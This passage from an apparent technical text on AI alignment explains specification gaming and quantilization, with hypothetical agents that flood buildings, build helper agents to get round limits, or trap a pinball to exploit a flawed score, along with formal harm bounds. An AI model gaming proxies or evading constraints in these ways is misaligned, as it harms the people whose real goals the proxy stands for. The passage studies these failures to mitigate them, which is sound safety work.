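The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving an AI the goal of making people smile, with smiles it could learn to recognize from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. The score counts faces but ignores their size, and smaller faces use less material, so the system would score highest by making them as small as possible. Russell observed that variables left out of an objective often go to extremes, as the cooling time did at the two-product plant. Such losses are easy to prove in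 small models, where one can see what competes for the scarce resource. The claim about most goals is a hypothesis, and Yudkowsky considers the problem much less severe for systems that aren't very capable.

In another of his examples, an agent has to fill a cauldron, which needs four buckets of water. If its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the building. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers to do the carrying. The designers then try to remove the incentive to add more water by giving a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for less. The agent still floods the building, to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% in case a helper breaks down or somebody takes water out.

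That last agent's score has a ceiling, but the agent still maximizes its expected score, which is the probability of success. It therefore isn't a satisficer in Simon's sense. Simon's satisficer would take the first plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of success and would have no reason to look for one with 99.99%. So the pursuit of ever higher certainty is an objection to capping the objective, not to satisficing.

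The other half of the argument does apply to satisficers. Flooding the building also has at least a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron, so a satisficer will accept that plan if it comes up first. The same goes for building a second agent that maximizes. A satisficer won't necessarily accept an extreme plan, though. If one acceptable plan in a thousand is extreme and plans come up in random order, the risk is one in a thousand. Yudkowsky answers that a complex agent has many internal stages, and any stage that ranks plans can make the order non-random. For example, the stage that suggests plans might favour those that take up the least disk space, and the flood could be one of them.

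A designer can respond to this by keeping the aspiration level modest. If four careful buckets succeed 99.9% of the time, a level of 99.99% rules out the ordinary plan and leaves only extreme ones, just as the order for 41 tonnes ruled out every bridge that the engineer had estimated correctly. The designer can also penalize effort. With a penalty of 0.001 per extra bucket, even one extra bucket loses more than the 0.0009 that the added certainty is worth. But the penalty covers only the effects that the designer thought to count, and the 50-kilogram rule failed because it didn't count the helpers. The most promising response is to control where the plans come from, so that extreme ones rarely come up.

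### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this reply into a precise rule in a paper presented in 2016. A *quantilizer* starts with a *base distribution* γ, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a skilled person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, weighted by γ. A 10% quantilizer acts like the person on the best tenth of their days, as measured by the proxy.

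Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. For the actions it keeps, this is γ(a)/q, except that an action right at the cutoff may get less. For all others it is zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm from the trusted source. A 10% quantilizer can do at most 10 times as much harm on average, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound holds no matter how wrong the proxy is, because the proxy affects only which actions the quantilizer keeps.

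The same bound applies to broken constraints if c is 1 for a plan that breaks the true limit and 0 otherwise. If the plant's operators break the furnace limit with one plan in a thousand, a quantilizer that imitates them breaks it with at most 1% of its plans at q = 10% and at most 10% at q = 1%, even if the constraint model is useless. At q = 0.1%, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

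Best-of-n selection limits expected harm in a similar way. Each sample is action a with probability γ(a), so the chance of selecting a is at most n · γ(a), and expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses this method for language models that imitate capable people. It notes that a single sample is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, since both are rare in the base distribution.

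According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing also addresses the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people in the base distribution almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* contrasts this with an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible goals and maximizes the average. Such an agent only shifts the difficulty to specifying the probabilities. A quantilizer also shifts it, to choosing a base distribution, but people can at least observe the trusted source and count the harm it does.

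### When the bound is too weak

A hundredfold increase in risk is tolerable for spilled water but not for a catastrophe. If a careful person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each decision, a 1% quantilizer's chance may be as high as one in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, that means up to one disaster on average.

Repetition can increase the risk further when harm depends on a whole sequence of actions. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% in each of ten decisions, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was for the trusted person, even though every step is ordinary. If each decision causes its own separate harm, and earlier decisions don't change what later ones can do, the factor stays at 10. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

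Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what a quantilizer can guarantee. He writes the true value of an action as the proxy plus an unmeasured part, and assumes that the unmeasured part averages no less than −k under the base distribution. If it is never positive, the quantilizer's true value is on average at least

average proxy value − k/q

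If q is chosen well, no other strategy has a better guarantee in this case. A strategy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would do worse if all the unmeasured harm came from that action.

Suppose the proxy is standard normal under the base distribution:

| Fraction kept, q | Average proxy value | Guarantee if k = 0.01 | Guarantee if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
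| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 | −7.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 | −96.63 |

The proxy gain grows slowly as q shrinks, while the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/q. With k = 0.01, lowering q from 10% to 1% adds almost nothing to the guarantee, and lowering it further eliminates the guarantee.

The guarantee fails if unmeasured benefit has no limit. Suppose half of a person's actions do 1,000 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, so the person looks safe, but a quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. Carey also proves that when unmeasured harm has a known maximum but unmeasured benefit doesn't, either plain maximizing or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. *When to use quantilization* notes that an AI system's actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms, which makes it hard to defend any such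 limit for a system with broad powers. A limit is more plausible for a narrow task like running a furnace.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested the method in three simple simulated games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the ordinary score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

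The quantilizers learned to imitate the human games with the highest proxy scores. For comparison, Carey trained one agent for each game to maximize the proxy and another to imitate all the human games. The maximizers found the flaw in every game. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three games.

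The quantilizers rarely beat plain imitation, however. The 1% quantilizer did substantially better than imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the pinball result, since there were only 380 recorded games, compared with 3,835 recordings for the robot, and the top 1% of 380 is about four. The guarantee also applies to an exact quantilizer, and these agents only approximated one.

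### A weak agent with a flawed proxy

The claim that a flawed proxy can still help if the agent is weak enough rests on a theorem from March 2026, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls "Goldilocks' Law".

The baseline is a random choice among the policies that would do best on average if one had to choose knowing nothing about the environment or about what people want. A randomly initialized neural network is a typical example, useless but harmless. The agent then maximizes

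λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL divergence from the baseline

where λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the baseline. As λ grows, it shifts probability toward policies with a high proxy reward, multiplying each one's baseline weight by e^(λ · proxy reward) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

By the theorem, for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the baseline at some λ above zero. The theorem applies when the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, rewards depend only on outcomes, and the baseline policies sometimes differ in how well they really do, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

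The proof builds a proxy of the form

proxy = η · (true reward) + independent noise

where η is a small positive number. At λ = 0, the true value rises with λ at a rate of η times the average variance of the true value among the baseline policies. This is positive, so a little optimization helps.

The gain may be very small. Suppose there are two baseline policies, one worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. With η = 0.1, noise of standard deviation 1 and λ = 0.1, the expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.5025. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or the point at which to stop. It also doesn't cover every flawed proxy, because the noise in the proof is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one. Optimizing a proxy that falls when the true reward rises would do damage from the first step.

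Unusually, the agent in the theorem also knows its environment fully and is limited only by the penalty. If the proxy reward always lies within a range of width R, the penalty keeps every policy's probability below e^(λR) times its baseline value, and the quantilizer's bound on harm applies with e^(λR) in place of 1/q. The proof uses normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so no fixed factor of this kind applies to the theorem's own proxy.

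Limiting an agent also limits the good it can do. As an alternative, the paper suggests updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could then correct the proxy after seeing what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorems cover only a fixed proxy, and the paper leaves open when updating it would prevent a catastrophe.
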